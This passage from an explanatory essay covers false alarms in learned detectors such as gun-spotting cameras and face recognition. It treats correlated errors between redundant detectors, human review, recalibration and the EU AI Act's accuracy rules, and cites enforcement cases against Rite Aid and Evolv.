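Suppose, however, that 1% of harmless images show something long and dark in a person's hands. Each detector flags 10% of these images and no other harmless ones, so its overall false-positive rate is still 1 in 1,000. Even if the two detectors err independently within this group, both flag 1% of it, or 1 in 10,000 of all harmless images. That is 100 times the rate if their errors were independent across all harmless images.

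For two detectors with the same false-positive rate p, the general formula is

rate at which both raise a false alarm = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example ρ is only 0.1. When p is small, the second term dominates and the combined rate is roughly ρp. If engineers improved both detectors to one in a million and the correlation stayed at 0.1, the combined rate would be about 1 in 10 million, whereas independence would give 1 in a trillion.

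Software engineers discovered this problem when they tried to protect critical systems by having separate teams write the same program. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too, even if the teams never spoke. Two networks trained on similar photographs have even more in common than two programs written by separate teams.

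Testing may not reveal that failures are correlated. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Adding a different kind of sensor should reduce false alarms more than adding a second network. A metal detector doesn't respond to shape, so it won't flag a clarinet for looking like a rifle, although an umbrella with a steel shaft might set off both a metal detector and a camera-based detector. Requiring two detectors to agree can also miss more weapons. If each detector catches 90% of weapons, between 80% and 90% of weapons will set off both.

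### Human review

Even after a reviewer removes most false alarms, most of the remaining alerts can be false. Suppose 1 alert in 1,000 shows a real gun, and a reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alerts and confirms 90% of the real ones. About 8% of the confirmed alerts are then real. That is much higher than the 0.1% before review, but still too low to justify sending armed officers without further checks.

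The reviewer may also tend to make mistakes on the same images as the detector. A reviewer who sees only the same blurred frame has no extra information about whether the object is a gun. Reviewers are more useful if they can replay the video, switch to another camera or call someone at the scene.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, in a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Similarly, a guard who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts may dismiss a real one. Airports counter this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the images that screeners see, which keeps screeners alert and measures how much they miss.

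EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and requires that the person have a workable role, training and the means to intervene. A reviewer needs time, which Uber's operator did not have once the alert sounded. The reviewer's decision also has to reach everyone who might act. At Kenwood High School, reviewers canceled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

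### Operating limits, monitoring and recalibration

A developer can restrict a detector to the conditions in which it was tested. Littlewood and Strigini support such restrictions by noting that a software reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that there was no way to convert it into a figure for another environment. Limits on speed, light level or camera model are easy to enforce because a computer can check them. A limit such as "no unfamiliar objects" would require a second detector to recognize unfamiliar objects, and that detector would make errors too. Some limits also reduce protection, since a school that switched off its gun detector whenever it rained would be unprotected on those days.

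Operators of a running detector can track how many alarms it raises each day. Suppose a school district averages 10 independent false alerts a day. It would get 20 or more by chance on about one day in 290. If the false-positive rate doubled, more than half of all days would reach 20, so staff would probably notice within two days.

The method is much less effective for a detector that rarely raises alarms. If a detector averages one false alarm a year and its rate rises tenfold, the next one would take about five weeks to appear and would not look unusual by itself. Totals can also hide local changes. If 100 cameras each produce one false alert a week and the rate at one of them rises tenfold, the total increases by only 9%. And counting alarms will not expose an attacker who needs only one false alarm.

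If the count has changed, operators can collect new target-free samples and reset the threshold. They should also do this whenever the vendor updates the model, because the same score can mean different things in different models. In Sandireddy's tests of two fire detectors, the typical threshold for missing 5% of fires was 0.277 for one and 0.420 for the other.

Recalibration can go wrong if the new samples contain hidden targets. Suppose a company calibrates a malware detector on 999 files that it believes to be clean, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score to get a false-positive rate of 1%. If ten of the files are undiscovered malware with the highest scores, the threshold will be the lowest of those ten scores, and the detector will miss any malware that doesn't score above it.

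A new threshold also doesn't improve the detector itself. When Sandireddy lowered the target for missed fires from 5% to 1%, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%, depending on the detector and the scoring rule. Some of the missed images had a score of zero, so any threshold low enough to catch them would set off an alarm on every image.

### Who or what should decide?

These safeguards reduce the risk but don't guarantee a false-positive rate. There are three main views on what a learned detector should be allowed to do without that guarantee.

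The most cautious answer is that a detector's alarm should never be enough for a serious action, such as an arrest or an armed response. Nearly all alarms for rare targets are false. Nobody can guarantee a limit on the false-positive rate for objects that were missing from the tests, and an opponent can cause false alarms on purpose. A faulty update can also repeat the same mistake on every camera that uses it, while a tired guard makes mistakes in only one place. Checking one more piece of evidence often takes only a minute.

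This argument is strong for schools and police forces, where someone can usually check an alarm before acting, but weaker where waiting is dangerous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, has found that automatic emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half. Most of that benefit would disappear if the driver had to confirm each alarm. A general ban on acting without a guaranteed failure rate would also ground every airliner, because conventional software has no guaranteed rate either.

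Others would treat a detector like any other imperfect evidence. Guards, eyewitnesses and medical tests have no computed error rate, yet people act on them because experience has shown roughly how often they are wrong. It would then be fair to compare the detector with current practice. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the overall risk because human surgeons often fail too. A false-positive rate measured on a few thousand local samples and monitored afterwards may be better evidence than anyone has about how often guards are wrong.

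This approach works well when targets are common or a false alarm does little harm. A test of a few thousand samples can establish a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, but when targets are rare, nearly all alarms at that rate are still false. The approach also depends on operators keeping records, and only two British police forces had audited the required number of their face searches.

The third option is to use the network only to select candidates, and to raise an alarm only when a candidate passes a second test with a known false-positive rate. The errors of the network and the test need not be independent. An input can cause a false alarm only if it passes the second test, so the false-positive rate of the whole system cannot exceed that of the test, however badly the network performs. Watermark detectors use a version of this idea, and Gebhard and colleagues recommended it for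 detecting gravitational waves. Workplace drug testing similarly uses a cheap screening test to select samples for more accurate analysis by mass spectrometry, although its false-positive rates are measured rather than guaranteed.

The final test's guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over all harmless inputs, and the rate may be higher among those the network selects. Suppose the test wrongly passes 1 harmless input in 10,000, and the network forwards 1 in 1,000. The network may forward every harmless input that fools the test, and then 10% of the harmless inputs it forwards will pass. For designs in which a simple, trusted system backs up a learned one, the FAA asks why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safety. Sometimes the reason is cost or speed, as in drug testing.

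This is the best of the three options where a suitable test exists, because it limits the rate without requiring trust in the network. No such test exists for guns on camera. The closest substitute is to have a person take a better look, and that person's error rate also has to be measured. For gun detection, the choice is between the first two options, and it should depend on how much harm a false alarm and a delay would each do.

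### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not set a maximum false-positive rate. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics used in the instructions. Providers must also test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance.

The declaration's usefulness depends on which metric it reports. If one image in a million shows a gun, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9999% accurate. A buyer needs the false-positive rate, the inputs used to measure it and the number of samples. The Act does require instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

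When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply to some of the most serious uses.

A second check helps, but the two checks are not independent when both people compare the same two photographs. In a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. If two officers with that error rate made independent mistakes, both would accept about 2% of wrong matches. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would accept about 8%.

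None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for biometric systems in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
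| Products under EU product-safety law, and their safety components | August 2, 2028 |
| Earlier systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |
| Other earlier systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A shop that installs a face-recognition system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these requirements applying. The Council's text also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on how to monitor systems after sale, including a template, by September 2, 2027.

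Many safety-critical detectors fall outside the Act's direct requirements. Cars and aircraft have their own EU laws, which are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal for that purpose. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments moved machinery into the same category. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, but a component still qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A gun detector that does not identify people is not clearly on the list of high-risk uses, so a school might buy one without receiving any declaration of its accuracy.

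Elsewhere, courts and regulators have applied more general laws. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC's complaint alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had no procedure for tracking the rate of false matches, and had wrongly accused customers of shoplifting.

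In 2024, the FTC also took action against the weapon-scanner maker Evolv, alleging that it had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The same year, Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. That settlement forbids officers to arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone.
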